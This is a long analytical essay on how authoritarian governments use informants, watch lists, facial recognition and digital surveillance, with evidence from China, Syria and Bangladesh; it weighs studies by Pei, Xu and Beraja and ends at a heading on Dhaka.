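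In an interview with Cheung (2024), *Minxin Pei on China's Surveillance State*, Pei said that only about 3 per cent of what informants (*xinxiyuan*) report counts as "enemy intelligence", such as what a dissident or a member of Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, is doing. The other 97 per cent is about what is happening in society, including trouble that may be developing. Even 3 per cent can be useful when there are many reports. If six million active informants each sent in one report a year, 180,000 reports would be about political enemies.

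The police run separate networks and keep them more secret. They recruit "special intelligence personnel" (*teqing*), while officers on the beat have their own "ears and eyes" (*ermu*). The best evidence on what these people do is in a police history from Shaanxi province, whose figures stop in 2003. About 10 per cent infiltrated suspected gangs, dissident groups and underground churches, 40 per cent watched places such as railway stations and shopping centres, and the other half passed on whatever they heard. Pei says one province's police network had about four informants per 10,000 people, which would mean some 560,000 at the same ratio nationwide.

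Local police credit informants with stopping protests. In 2008 the secret police in Miyi, a county in Sichuan, learned from informants that schoolteachers were trying to organise a strike online and that other residents planned to block a construction site. These examples come from the police's own yearbooks, which report successes and leave out protests that informants missed. Pei adds that informants can deter people without reporting anything, since anyone who suspects a colleague of informing will find it harder to organise.

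### The two watch lists

The state keeps two main lists of people for informants and police to watch. The police run one of them, the Key Population list, which Pei puts at roughly 5 million people. Most are drug users or former prisoners, who stay on the list for five years after release. Only about 3 per cent count as political threats, which would be some 150,000 people. The police reportedly dislike the programme because it involves so many visits and so much paperwork.

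Local authorities keep the other list, Key Individuals, which is somewhat larger and much more political. It includes Falun Gong members, army veterans, worshippers at underground churches and people who repeatedly petition higher officials about local injustices. A national database holds their details, so police in another city receive an alert when one of them arrives. Pei estimates that the two lists together cover 7.3 to 12.7 million people, less than 1 per cent of the population. Cameras and online monitoring cover far more people but much less closely.

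A government with detailed records on individuals may still repress whole groups. In Xinjiang the authorities interned an estimated one million people, mostly Muslims, in re-education camps. The Jamestown Foundation's *“Key Individuals Management” and the Roots of China’s Anti-Muslim Surveillance System* traces the region's home inspections, blacklists and biometric records partly to older watch-list programmes. Blaydes argued from the case of Iraq that governments punish whole groups when they know too little about individuals. Xinjiang's government did so despite knowing a great deal about individuals, perhaps because records of people's movements don't reveal what they believe. Pei thinks this kind of brutality defeats the purpose of surveillance, which is to deter opponents without it.

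### Grid management and false reports

In 2004, Beijing's Dongcheng district tried out grid management, a more systematic way of watching everyone. Local governments divide neighbourhoods into cells of about 1,000 people, each with an attendant who reports problems by smartphone. The party leadership adopted the system nationally in 2013, and by the end of 2016 it officially covered 93 per cent of communities.

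Attendants check on fire hydrants and rubbish as well as people. In *Grid Management*, Pei cites a township in Ningxia whose rules require an attendant to visit ten households and report at least one incident each week, and to call on "key petitioners" every day. Superiors penalise attendants whose poor work leads to a protest.

Attendants who must meet a weekly quota have a reason to invent issues when they find none. Pei found that about 90 per cent of the issues rural attendants reported were trivial or useless. A worse problem, described in Deng, Demes and Chen's *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, is that local officials may exaggerate or make up small hazards, such as dirty restaurants, to take credit for solving them, while leaving out mass protests that would make them look bad. Shanghai's Jing'an district tracks attendants' patrols through wristbands, though these cannot show whether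 attendants reported what they saw. Brown University's Population Studies and Training Center (2026) summarises research arguing that such monitoring reduces shirking.

The early weeks of Covid-19 show how officials' career concerns can keep bad news from Beijing. In December 2019 the party chose Wuhan to host its first national conference on modern urban governance, partly to show off the city's grids. Perry's *China's Governance in the "New Era" of Xi Jinping* summarises Dali Yang's study of what followed. The mayor, who hoped for promotion, had reason to silence doctors who tried to warn the public. Officials did not activate an expensive national system for reporting diseases, and the head of China's disease-control agency learned of the outbreak from social media. The grids were much worse at getting unwelcome news to Beijing than at carrying out orders, and they then helped the authorities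 confine more than 10 million people for 76 days.

Many grids were also new in name only. One full-time attendant per 1,000 people, at 3,000 yuan a month, would cost 50.4 billion yuan a year, or about 4 per cent of local public security budgets. The central government provided no dedicated money, so many local governments gave neighbourhood staff new titles. In Dazhou, a city in Sichuan, only 3 per cent of attendants were paid full-timers. Mittelstaedt (2021), in *The grid management system in contemporary China*, likewise sees the grids as an extension of existing structures.

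### Whether people matter more than machines

Pei argues that Chinese surveillance depends mainly on organisation and labour, and that technology supplements them. A mask can defeat a facial recognition camera, and aluminium foil can block a phone signal. Before the national parliament meets each March, officials knock on the doors of people on the watch lists to make sure they are at home, and sometimes assign five people to watch one target. Pei thinks other dictatorships can buy China's cameras but will not get the same control from them, because they lack a party with members in every workplace and village.

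He still credits the technology with making the Chinese system far more capable than the Stasi. He told Cheung that police in Shanghai can know someone has arrived from Beijing as soon as that person turns on their phone. He also acknowledges that the technical details are secret and that outsiders mostly see purchasing records. Yearbooks contain far more information about staff than about software, so the evidence would make labour look more important even if the two mattered equally. The case for labour is strongest for the 1990s and 2000s, and weaker since the police connected cameras, phones and databases.

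Digital surveillance may also do less social damage than informants. In a survey experiment, Xu (2023), *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences*, gave college students in two regions of China different information about surveillance. Digital surveillance was less likely than in-person spying to undermine their trust in other people. If that holds outside universities, a government that replaces informants with software could avoid some of the lasting distrust that researchers found in East Germany.

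Pei sees three main weaknesses in the system. First, it monitors known threats and cannot foresee unknown ones, such as the people with no political record who joined the protests against Covid lockdowns in 2022. Second, local governments pay about 85 per cent of domestic security costs, and many are short of cash. Third, cameras need constant cleaning in a dusty country, and networks need repairs and updates.

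The third is overload, which Pei suggests could happen if the share of people who need watching rose from 1 to 2 per cent. That threshold is Pei's judgement, not a measured limit. In an average county of about 500,000 residents, the list would grow from 5,000 names to 10,000. Assigning five people to watch each of the riskiest 2 per cent on the list before a sensitive date would then take 1,000 watchers instead of 500, probably during a slump that had also cut the county's tax revenue. The police could make room for new targets by dropping some of the drug users and former prisoners who fill the Key Population list.

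### When arresting people is cheaper than helping them

Xu's earlier study, *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, examines how local governments changed their behavior once the police had better databases. Co-optation means winning support with benefits. In Xu's theory, a ruler chooses between providing public services to keep moderates from protesting and arresting radicals, depending on how well the police can identify the radicals. Buying off radicals one by one is impractical because they would demand a lot and neither side could trust the other to keep the bargain.

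Suppose a county has 20 radicals. A new clinic would cost 2 million yuan a year and keep the moderates content. Holding one prisoner costs 50,000 yuan a year. If only one suspect in four is a radical, the police have to arrest 80 people to catch all 20, which costs 4 million yuan a year, so the county builds the clinic. If better records raise the police's accuracy to four in five, they need only 25 arrests, which cost 1.25 million yuan a year, so the county makes the arrests and doesn't build the clinic.

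There is no protest in either case. But with better information, 25 people are in prison, five of them wrongly identified as radicals, and everyone else has lost a clinic. The residents had the clinic only because the government could not tell which of them was dangerous. A researcher who only counted protests would miss this harm.

Governments can also punish the people they identify without imprisoning them. Xu cites research on Venezuela, where Hugo Chávez's government circulated a list of several million voters who had tried to remove him from office in 2004. The listed voters' earnings fell by about 5 per cent.

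### Testing the theory on the Golden Shield

Xu tested the theory using the Golden Shield Project, which the Ministry of Public Security proposed in 1998. Its first phase, completed in 2005, linked local databases of residents' photographs, identity numbers and addresses to a list of people the police wanted to watch closely. Terminals in hotels, internet cafés and stations scanned identity cards. The system alerted police automatically, whereas the Stasi's clerks had searched their card indexes only when an officer asked. When a blacklisted petitioner booked a ticket to Beijing, for example, the local police received an alert and sent officers to stop the journey.

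Xu used difference-in-differences, which compares how much an outcome changed in places that got the system with how much it changed elsewhere. If security spending rose by 40 per cent in the first group and 30 per cent in the second, the method attributes the extra 10 percentage points to the system. This works only if both groups would have changed at the same pace without the system. They had moved roughly in parallel before 2006.

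About 40 of China's 320 or so prefectures, the level of government above the county, won ministry awards in 2006 for completing the first phase well. Xu treated their counties as having the system and the rest as not yet having it. After 2005, the counties with the system spent an estimated 11.6 per cent more on police, prosecutors and courts than they would have without it. A second method, which accounts for each county's spending in the previous year, gives 3.6 per cent. Xu regards the two figures as upper and lower bounds. The data end in 2007, so they cover only two years after completion, and the police departments in the winning prefectures may have been ambitious ones that would have spent more anyway.

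To study the effect on arrests, Xu used the project's second phase, which put street cameras in 660 pilot counties and districts between 2008 and 2012. A US congressional commission's database has 4,531 usable records of political detentions from 2006 to 2017, an average of 0.13 per county per year. Each pilot area had an average of 0.095 more detentions a year than expected from the comparison (standard error 0.028). This is a large proportional increase, but it amounts to only about 63 extra recorded detentions a year across all 660 pilots. Without Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, the estimated increase is 0.109, or 0.042 with the second method.

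The pilot counties were spread fairly evenly across provinces, and earlier arrests did not predict which counties took part. The timing is more of a problem, because the last and largest wave of cameras came into operation in 2012, just before Xi Jinping's government began the crackdown on lawyers and activists that Deng and colleagues describe. If the crackdown fell hardest on cities, where the project mainly installed cameras, arrests there could have risen even without the cameras. By 2017 the pilot counties and the other counties had similar numbers of political prisoners again. Xu suggests that the police may have already arrested most dissidents, or that dissidents had learned to hide, but the data cannot show which.

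### What happened to public spending

After the first phase, counties with the Golden Shield spent about 29 million yuan more on security, 31 million less on welfare and 10 million less on agriculture than expected from a comparison with other counties. Education spending showed no clear change. Welfare budgets may still have grown, but more slowly than in other counties.

These figures fit the theory, but they also fit the simpler explanation that counties spent more on the police and so had less left for everything else. Xu rejects this explanation because the estimated cuts to welfare, education and agriculture add up to about 60 per cent more than the rise in security spending. However, that gap is smaller than its standard error, by a rough calculation that treats the four estimates as independent. Xu's comparison also holds each county's total spending constant, so extra money for security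 has to come from elsewhere in the budget.

In the second phase, pilot counties had 2.4 per cent fewer hospital beds and produced 4.7 per cent less grain than expected from the comparison, but showed no detectable change in welfare centres or school enrolment. Xu uses crop production as a proxy for government support for farming. But harvests could also have fallen because expanding towns took over farmland, and fast-growing places may have been more likely to get cameras.

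The arrest results are therefore better evidence for Xu's theory than the spending results are. Still, local officials do seem to have used improved information more to police people than to help them. Bulgaria's party, by contrast, used complaints to decide which grievances to relieve. This may be partly because complaints describe problems that officials can repair, such as a leaking roof, whereas police can use train ticket records to decide whom to stop.

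### How much credit surveillance deserves for the party's survival

Pei told China Leadership Monitor that surveillance deserves "only partial credit" for keeping the party in power, because a booming economy kept most people fairly satisfied and produced fewer enemies to watch. On Democracy Paradox he said surveillance would remain an obstacle to democracy but "will not be the decisive factor". Some readers think he gives surveillance the main credit. Alrawi (2024), in *Pei's Sentinel State*, takes the book to show that human spying, not economic factors, keeps the party in power.

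The caution is justified because the economy, the police and the camera network all grew together from the early 1990s until the late 2010s, so the party's survival in those years cannot show which mattered most. Nationalism may also have won it support, and neither Pei's yearbooks nor Xu's county data measure that. Perry notes that surveys before the pandemic consistently found high political satisfaction, though some respondents may have given the safe answer. Later surveys found much more discontent and pessimism. The party's record under those conditions is a better test of repression than the boom years were, but it is still short.

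Xu's study also cannot settle whether information-processing capacity makes authoritarian regimes more durable. It measures arrests and budgets, not protests, and like the East German county study, it compares places under a single regime.

The events of 1989 are also hard to reconcile with a theory that regimes survive mainly because of surveillance. The Chinese party got through its most dangerous protests before it had the Golden Shield or most of its present police force. Its leaders were divided over the protests, but those who wanted to use force prevailed and the army obeyed them. East Germany's leaders had one of the densest informant networks in history but did not use force when 70,000 people marched in Leipzig. Better surveillance may since have spared the Chinese party from having to decide again whether to use force.

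Pei thinks only insiders pose a plausible threat to Xi Jinping's rule today. If so, monitoring senior officials may matter more for Xi's survival than any other surveillance, and it is the kind outsiders know least about. Deng Xiaoping, China's leader in the 1980s, ordered the secret service never to spy on the leadership. Pei does not know whether it obeyed, but he says very senior leaders avoid talking at home.

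## China: facial recognition and local protest

Xu's data on arrests and budgets don't show whether better-equipped police face fewer protests. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested this for facial recognition in *AI-tocracy*. They concluded that local police in China buy more of it after unrest, that it weakens later unrest, and that its suppliers develop more products as a result. They call this cycle, in which the regime pays for more of the technology that strengthens it, "AI-tocracy".

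Their record of unrest comes from GDELT, a database whose software picks events out of news reports from around the world. The record contains 9,267 events in China from 2014 to 2020. Only about a quarter were protests. The rest were demands, such as calls for aid or a change of policy, and threats, such as threats to boycott something.

To track purchases, Beraja and colleagues matched 2,997,105 government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with a list of 7,837 companies that make facial-recognition products. Police and other security bodies signed 28,023 contracts with these companies. In August 2018, for example, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people. The contracts show what the police ordered, but not whether the systems worked or whether officers used them on protesters or ordinary criminals.

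### Police buy more after unrest

When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, the police there signed 0.20 standard deviations more facial-recognition contracts in the next quarter (standard error 0.04). That is roughly one extra contract for every 27 extra events. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest and much more just after it, which suggests that the police were reacting to it.

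The police also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. Departments that had bought facial recognition hired fewer officers a year later, and more of their new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. They seem to have reorganised their work around the technology, so they probably did not buy it for show. The technology appears to have replaced some labour in these departments, although Pei argues that Chinese surveillance depends mainly on labour.

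Beraja and colleagues also used the weather as an instrumental variable to check whether unrest caused the purchases. This gave larger estimates of between 0.35 and 0.38. But the method splits the data at random, and the estimate depends on the split. Across 100 splits, the median estimate was 0.24.

### A test that uses the weather

Beraja and colleagues compared how strongly places with more and less facial recognition reacted to conditions that favour unrest. They could not learn much by comparing the amount of unrest in these places, because police buy the technology where they have had trouble.

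They first predicted unrest from 18 weather measurements, such as rainfall, wind speed and visibility, and from whether unrest broke out elsewhere in China on the same day. A statistical procedure chose the combinations that predicted best. Thunder on a day of unrest elsewhere was among the strongest predictors, while weather on its own predicted little. The idea is that when people in many cities are ready to protest, local weather affects where protests happen.

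They then counted how much facial recognition each prefecture's police had accumulated by the end of the previous quarter, and checked whether favourable weather produced less unrest where this stock was larger. Leaving out the terms for the place, the quarter and the local economy, the result was

*unrest* = 0.92 × *weather* − 0.01 × *stock* − 0.23 × *weather* × *stock*,

with everything in standard deviations from the average. In a prefecture with an average stock, weather one standard deviation more favourable than usual raises unrest by 0.92. In a prefecture whose stock is one standard deviation above average, the same weather raises it by 0.92 − 0.23 = 0.69, which is a quarter less.

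The estimate of 0.23 has a standard error of 0.12, so the true reduction could be anything from almost nothing to about half. With all the controls included, the estimate is slightly larger and more clearly different from zero. When Beraja and colleagues looked at facial recognition and cameras together, they found a reduction of more than half. Cameras alone made no difference, presumably because someone still had to identify the people in the images.

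These estimates do not measure how many protests the technology prevented. In average weather, the stock has almost no relationship with unrest, while places with more facial recognition and cameras combined had more unrest. Police could have bought more of the technology where unrest was already high, which would explain the positive relationship and could also hide a real reduction in unrest. A few cities probably also have a large influence on the results, because the average prefecture had only 2.4 events a quarter and the standard deviation was 18.5.

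### Richer cities and calmer cities

Cities that buy a lot of facial recognition may also be richer or better run, which may be why they stay calm. Beraja and colleagues control for local income, population and government revenue, but only for how these affect the amount of unrest in each quarter. They do not account for the possibility that weather affects unrest less in richer cities.

The study used a placebo test to check whether good local government explained the result. Public hospitals, schools and banks also buy from facial-recognition companies, so if good government were the cause, their purchases should appear to reduce unrest too. The estimate for these purchases was −0.04 (standard error 0.03), compared with −0.23 for police purchases.

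The test supports the conclusion that police use of the technology matters, but less strongly than it appears to. The two estimates differ by 0.18, with a standard error of roughly 0.12 assuming they are independent, so the difference could be due to chance.

Other checks also support Beraja and colleagues' finding. Their estimate hardly changed when they allowed for earlier police hiring. The weather's effect was no different in cities with more past unrest or in cities whose leaders had better prospects of promotion.

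### What news reports miss

GDELT includes only unrest that somebody reported. Random mistakes, such as software filing an old strike under a new date, would mainly make the estimates less precise. Thinner news coverage in places with more facial recognition would be a more serious problem.

Suppose favourable weather doubles the number of protests from 10 to 20 in each of two cities. In the first, reporters hear of 40 per cent of protests, so the database shows a rise from 4 to 8. In the second, the police have more facial recognition and also frighten more witnesses, so reporters hear of only 30 per cent, and the database shows a rise from 3 to 6. The recorded increase is a quarter smaller in the second city, which matches the study's main finding, although both cities had the same number of protests.

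Beraja and colleagues argue that censors have generally left news of local unrest alone, and that Beijing may find such news useful for checking on local officials. They found similar levels of unrest in reports from Radio Free Asia, a US-funded broadcaster, and got similar results for protests, demands and threats, which differ in how sensitive they are. These are reasonable defences, but Radio Free Asia's sources may have feared the same police, and intimidation could reduce reports of all three kinds of event.

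### What the companies gained

In the other half of the cycle, companies that won their first security contract in a prefecture where unrest had been above the median in the previous quarter produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of about 49 per cent. Around half of the extra products were for commercial customers. These companies were also more likely to start exporting.

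Winning any government contract might help a company, so Beraja and colleagues compared companies that won security contracts with those that won contracts from hospitals, schools and similar bodies in places with similar levels of unrest. The companies with security contracts still produced 9.8 more products. Controlling for company size and contract value reduced the difference to 4.0 (standard error 3.8), although controlling for contract value may remove part of the effect the researchers wanted to measure.

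One explanation is that police contracts gave companies access to large amounts of data for training their software. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz, 2021) likewise argues that government surveillance data can help such research, but finds that authoritarian institutions still hold back innovation in general. A stronger industry could supply the police with better tools, but the data on software and exports cannot show whether this will make the regime last longer.

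Beraja told Dizikes (2023), in *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*, that the results suggest facial recognition "is effective in chilling unrest". But he and his colleagues say that it provides one part of China's coercive power, and that the country's stability does not yet rest mainly on AI. Like Xu's county data, their figures cover a single regime and cannot measure its survival.

### Protest counts since 2022

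Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political freedom, has counted acts of dissent in China since June 2022. Its China Dissent Monitor uses news reports, civil society groups and Chinese social media, which it searches partly with machine learning. The monitor recorded 668 events from June to September 2022, 95 per cent of them offline, according to The Washington Times (2022).

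The count then rose for several years. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2025 Issue 10* (2025) reported 1,392 events for July to September 2025, the sixth quarter in a row to show a year-on-year increase. *China Dissent Monitor 2025 Issue 11* (2026) reported 5,343 events for all of 2025, up 44 per cent from 3,704 in 2024.

The news-based data appear to miss most protests. GDELT recorded about 1,300 events a year in China, of which roughly 330 were protests. If protests in those years were even a third as common as in 2025, GDELT recorded fewer than one in five.

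Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor Issue 12* (2026) recorded 846 events from April to June 2026, 45 per cent fewer than a year earlier. *中國「異見」遍地開花！美NGO統計* (吳, 2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, reported that the monitor counted 948 from July to September, more than in the previous quarter but 33 per cent fewer than in the same months of 2025.

Freedom House attributes much of the fall to censorship. On 12 February 2026 China's internet regulator told social media platforms to remove or hide content that "incites negative feelings". From March to June, protest posts on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, were about 50 per cent below their level in the year before the campaign.

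This explanation is plausible, but fewer protests would also produce fewer posts. Deleting half the posts would also not necessarily halve the number of protests a researcher can find. If each protest had three posts and censors deleted half of all posts at random, seven protests in eight would, on average, still have at least one post. Censors could hide far more protests with the same number of deletions if they removed every post about each protest they targeted. The monitor's figures therefore cannot show how much of the fall was real.

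The earlier rise is also hard to interpret. Researchers may have become better at finding protests, and a property slump gave people more to protest about. The monitor cannot count protests that people planned but abandoned for fear of the police. Its coverage is also weakest for the places and events most relevant to the question. When Freedom House checked 2,970 Douyin posts about protests in 2025, two-thirds had disappeared. Censors removed posts especially often if they came from Beijing or Xinjiang or showed police detaining or hitting people.

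Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, cite the monitor's rising counts of dissent as a reason to doubt how well digital surveillance controls people. One of them, Kevin Slaten, leads the monitor's research, so their reading of the figures is not independent. They wrote in June 2026 that dissent had continued to rise, but by then the monitor's count was well below the previous year's. They acknowledge that surveillance may be suppressing some dissent.

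The rise in protests to 2025 is consistent with the findings of Beraja and colleagues. Their data end before the monitor begins, and facial recognition could reduce protest in a city while falling incomes increase it by more. The technology may also have little effect on the most common protests. Workers led 44 per cent of the events in July to September 2026 and homeowners 27 per cent, often over unpaid wages or disputes with property companies. On 21 October, nine builders in Shantou climbed onto the roof of an apartment block to demand their pay. Workers claiming unpaid wages have to identify themselves to get their money, so they have little reason to fear being identified by a camera.

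### Red health codes in Henan

During the pandemic, Chinese authorities gave people a health code on their phones that was typically green, yellow or red. A change of colour could stop someone from travelling, entering public places or leaving home. In 2022 savers lost access to their money at several rural banks in Henan province, and some planned to travel there to protest. Local officials reportedly turned their codes red (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026, *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*).

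This was targeted preventive repression that only required officials to match a list of savers with the health-code database, not to predict anything with AI. When the Golden Shield sent an alert about a petitioner's journey, officers still had to stop the petitioner. With red codes, the ordinary staff who checked codes at stations and doorways could stop savers without knowing why their codes were red.

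The red codes did not stop the protests. That July, savers gathered in Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, and the authorities soon began to repay the smaller deposits. The codes may have kept some people away, but they also gave the public evidence that officials would use a health measure for political purposes. People who already resented quarantine orders they could not appeal had another reason to distrust the system.

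### The White Paper protests

In October 2022, banners attacking Xi Jinping's rule appeared on Sitong Bridge in Beijing. In November, after a fire in Urumqi caused deaths that many people blamed on lockdown barriers, crowds in several cities protested against the pandemic controls. Many people held up blank sheets of paper, which gave the protests their name. The sheets carried no forbidden slogan for the police to punish. Some protesters criticised the central leadership and the political system as well as the lockdowns.

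Crowds gathered even in Beijing and Shanghai, whose governments Beraja and colleagues single out as heavy users of surveillance. Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that a system designed to identify individuals worked poorly against a large crowd with a shared frustration.

On 7 December the government announced its broadest relaxation of the pandemic rules since the outbreak began. The protests probably contributed, but the leadership might have relaxed the rules soon anyway, because the economy was suffering and local governments were struggling to enforce them. The authorities also detained or pressured some protesters and suppressed public discussion and commemoration of the protests.

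Anastasopoulos and Lian call such swings between strict and loose control "threshold whiplash" and link them to a general argument about prediction errors. The pandemic fits that argument poorly, because many people were angry about the lockdowns themselves, and the government would still have confined millions of people even if its system had classified everyone correctly. The protests are better evidence that a government can provoke opposition by controlling people's daily lives too closely.

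### Prevention and containment

Surveillance failed to prevent mass protests in November 2022. People in several cities protested within days of each other, even though the police had cameras, phone data, watch lists and informants. Beraja and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Even if facial recognition cuts the effect of conditions that favour protest by a quarter, a grievance that most of the country shares can easily outweigh that reduction.

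The other reading is that surveillance limited later protests. Once people had gone home, the police could trace some of them. Phone records may have helped more than facial recognition, since many of the protesters wore masks. People who know that the police can come to their door a week later may decide against protesting again. The events Freedom House has recorded since then have mostly been local disputes.

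But the government dropped its lockdown policy, which had set off the protests, at almost the same time as the police pursued the protesters, and either step could have ended the protests. Both applied across the country, so researchers cannot compare a city that had only the arrests with one that had only the concession. The evidence that policing contained the protests would be stronger if they had stopped while the lockdowns continued.

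Later local protests provide some evidence about what the police can do when the government makes no comparable concession. In August 2025 hundreds of people in Jiangyou, a city in Sichuan, protested because they thought officials had been too lenient in a violent bullying case. After police broke up the crowd, thousands came out that evening, some chanting "give us back democracy". In June 2026 residents of Chongqing protested over a man accused of killing cats and dogs. The police detained some of them on the first day and ended the protest by force on the fourth. In both cities arrests or force first made the crowd larger, but police on the street then ended the protest before it became a national movement. Freedom House has still counted at least 30 large protests over harm to people or animals since 2024.

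It is therefore plausible that facial recognition helps contain individual protesters and local protests, but there is little evidence that it kept the party in power in 2022. The leadership could end the lockdowns without threatening its rule, because it would still control the army, the police and the press. East Germany's leaders had no such concession to offer in 1989, because their regime could not survive for long with an open border.

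## Syria, Bangladesh and Iran: regimes with digital surveillance in crisis

In 2022 China's leaders could respond to a wave of protest by dropping the policy that had set it off. Three other governments with digital surveillance have since faced crises that they could not settle so easily. Sheikh Hasina's government in Bangladesh fell in August 2024, and Bashar al-Assad's regime in Syria fell that December. Iran's regime survived a nationwide uprising in January 2026 by killing thousands of people. In each case, the questions are what the government could see, what it knew beforehand, and what decided the outcome.

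### What Syria's intelligence branches knew

From 1970, the Assad family ruled Syria through more than 14 major intelligence branches, according to New Lines' *How Syria's Dictatorship Lost the War of Information*. The branches hid information from each other, even when this let wanted men escape. They kept most of their information on paper. One engineer spent six months in a basement cell because he shared his name, his parents' names and his home town with a wanted man, a mistake that a link to the civil registry would have cleared up.

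Their electronic surveillance started late. A directorate founded between 2006 and 2008 bought Chinese equipment that China's own army had retired, and its 20 staff listened to a few selected telephone lines. Two branches received modern kits for intercepting mobile phones in 2015, but only a landline connected them, and a four-line document took half an hour to send. These details come from former officers in exile, who may want to blame their old superiors.

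The branches collected much more information through people. The Irish Times' *Inside Assad's surveillance state* (2025) describes leaked files full of "studies" of individuals, which officials ordered when someone wanted a government job, a transfer or permission to travel. Many studies began with the *mukhtar*, the neighbourhood official who registers births and residents. One *mukhtar* told the newspaper that he kept his answers as neutral as he could and tried to negotiate a bribe when an arrest looked certain. According to Syria's new government, the old one wanted more than eight million people for "political reasons", about a third of the population. A list that long gives the police little idea of whom to worry about. China's two main watch lists, by comparison, cover less than 1 per cent of its people.

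The branches also watched the army. A 2015 file on a colonel, which ABC News found in a Damascus headquarters, contained many pages of informants' reports and a note advising officers to keep monitoring him. Such files may have helped Assad avoid a coup during 13 years of civil war.

### Internet access and targeted killing

Syria's government sometimes left the internet on in places where it was fighting rebels, and sometimes cut it off. Gohdes (2020), in *Repression Technology*, argues that this choice affected whom the government killed. When people communicate online, security forces can learn who their opponents are and where to find them, which is most useful in areas the government does not fully control. Cutting the connection makes it harder for the opposition to organise, but it also deprives security forces of that information.

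To test this, Gohdes sorted records of killings in the war into targeted and untargeted ones, using software that learned from examples people had labelled (supervised text classification). Gohdes then compared Syria's governorates, or provinces, by level of internet access. Those with more access had more targeted repression and less indiscriminate violence. In preliminary results presented at a conference (Gohdes 2014), about a quarter of killings were targeted where broadband was fully accessible.

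That figure is a share of all killings, so it can fall when indiscriminate killings rise, even if the army kills as many chosen targets as before. Suppose the army kills 100 people in a province in a month, 25 of them as chosen targets. It does the same the next month but also shells a town, killing another 100 people and destroying the telephone exchange. The targeted share falls from 25 to 12.5 per cent just as the internet goes down, although the army has lost no information. A government that plans an indiscriminate attack may also cut the internet in advance to stop people from warning others or filming it.

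Edward Snowden, the former American intelligence contractor, said that a failed American hacking operation caused Syria's outage of late 2012. Gohdes told EFF, a digital rights group, that leaving this outage out of a separate study of nationwide shutdowns made no real difference to the results. *Repression in the Digital Age* (Gohdes 2024) adds evidence from Iran and a global comparison, in which shutdowns again accompany larger and less selective repression.

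The pattern is therefore fairly well supported, though the reason for it is less certain. The pattern also concerns whom a government kills, not whether it survives. Assad's government could have become better at finding opponents without becoming more likely to stay in power.

### Why Assad fell in eleven days

On 27 November 2024 the Islamist rebel group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS) attacked from Syria's north-west. It captured Aleppo, the country's second city, on 29 November, Hama on 5 December and Damascus on 8 December.

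Assad's government probably expected an attack of some kind. The rebels had told Turkey of their plan six months earlier, according to Cyprus Mail's *Rebels told Turkey about attack plan six months ago* (2024). The HTS leader, Ahmad al-Sharaa, later said that Assad's government had also known and failed to stop it. As the victor, he had reason to say this, but Belhadj Klaz (2024), in *The Collapse of the Syrian Regime*, notes that the army had reinforced its positions around Aleppo. One of the intelligence services still had the capacity to investigate a group of journalists less than two months before the collapse, according to OCCRP's *Documents Found After the Fall of Assad Show Syrian Intelligence Spying* (2024).

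The government lacked soldiers who would fight. *How Assad's army collapsed in Syria*, a Reuters investigation carried by Citizen Digital, describes Farhan al-Khouli, a conscript paid $40 a month. His outpost near the front had three men instead of the nine it should have had. When his commander phoned to warn him that rebels were coming and tell him to stand his ground, Khouli changed into civilian clothes, dropped his rifle and walked away. Soldiers who saw others leaving threw down their weapons too. Kuran's account of sudden revolutions, in which each person waits to see what others do, fits this army at least as well as it fits a crowd of protesters.

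Assad may not have known how weak the army was. Officers took bribes to let soldiers go home, or sent them home and kept their pay, so the payroll must have listed men who were absent. Colonel Makhlouf Makhlouf told Reuters that anyone who complained about corruption had to answer questions at a military court. The people who could have reported the missing soldiers were afraid to, which is a simple case of the dictator's information problem.

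Once the attack began, surveillance of the troops was little help. Air Intelligence, an agency close to the Assad family, accused its own men of "laxity" at checkpoints and threatened to punish them without leniency, but the threat depended on somebody staying to carry it out. Orders were also confused. Daraj's *“Strategic Redeployment” or Retreat?* (2025) describes documents in which security officials favoured redeployment while military commanders emphasised readiness for battle.

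Researchers disagree about the deeper cause. Belhadj Klaz blames the intelligence services, which dominated the army for decades and lived off it like competing gangs, and treats corruption and desertion as consequences. Sayigh (2024), in *Anatomy of a Military Fall*, puts more weight on two broken bargains, one with Assad's own Alawite minority, which had lost tens of thousands of men defending him and grown steadily poorer, and one with the generals, who realised that he could no longer obtain foreign help.

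The loss of foreign help best explains when the regime fell. The intelligence services had dominated the army since long before 2011, yet the regime survived the worst years of the war. By then Iranian officers and their allies were running much of the army's command, while Russia bombed the rebels. Many of the Iranians left in spring 2024 after Israeli air strikes, and most fighters from the Lebanese group Hezbollah had left by October. Russia still bombed the advancing rebels, but no effective ground force remained to take advantage of the strikes.

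New Lines' *How a Spyware App Compromised Assad's Army* describes a fake charity app that spread among Assad's officers from early summer 2024. The app offered about $40 a month for an officer's name, rank and exact unit, and installed spyware on the phone. The magazine estimates that thousands of phones were affected, but could not establish who ran the app or whether the rebels used the information it collected.

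### What Bangladesh bought

Hasina's government had much newer equipment than Assad's. Bangladesh spent nearly $190 million on at least 160 surveillance technologies between 2015 and 2025, according to research by the Tech Global Institute, a non-profit, summarised by Dhaka Stream. The National Telecommunication Monitoring Centre (NTMC) spent more than $100 million of this from 2018 to 2024, The New Nation reports, partly on deep packet inspection, which examines the contents of internet traffic. Bangladesh also imported Cellebrite tools, which extract data from seized phones, and the spyware FinFisher and Predator.

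Other purchases show how many kinds of monitoring the agencies wanted:

- A "Web Intelligence" system for the NTMC cost $2 million in 2019, and a system for tracking mobile phones cost military intelligence $500,000 in 2021, according to export records cited by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.
- The NTMC bought vehicle-mounted equipment that could intercept encrypted messages and put spyware on phones, as Freedom House noted.
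- The Rapid Action Battalion, an elite police force, repeatedly tried to buy IMSI catchers, which imitate a phone mast to identify the phones nearby. Privacy International's *Amid Crackdown in Bangladesh, Government Forces Continue Spytech Shopping Spree* describes how Switzerland blocked one sale.

Procurement records do not show how well these tools worked or how often agents used them against the opposition. But Hasina's police knew who was leading the protests in 2024.

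### The army's choice in Dhaka

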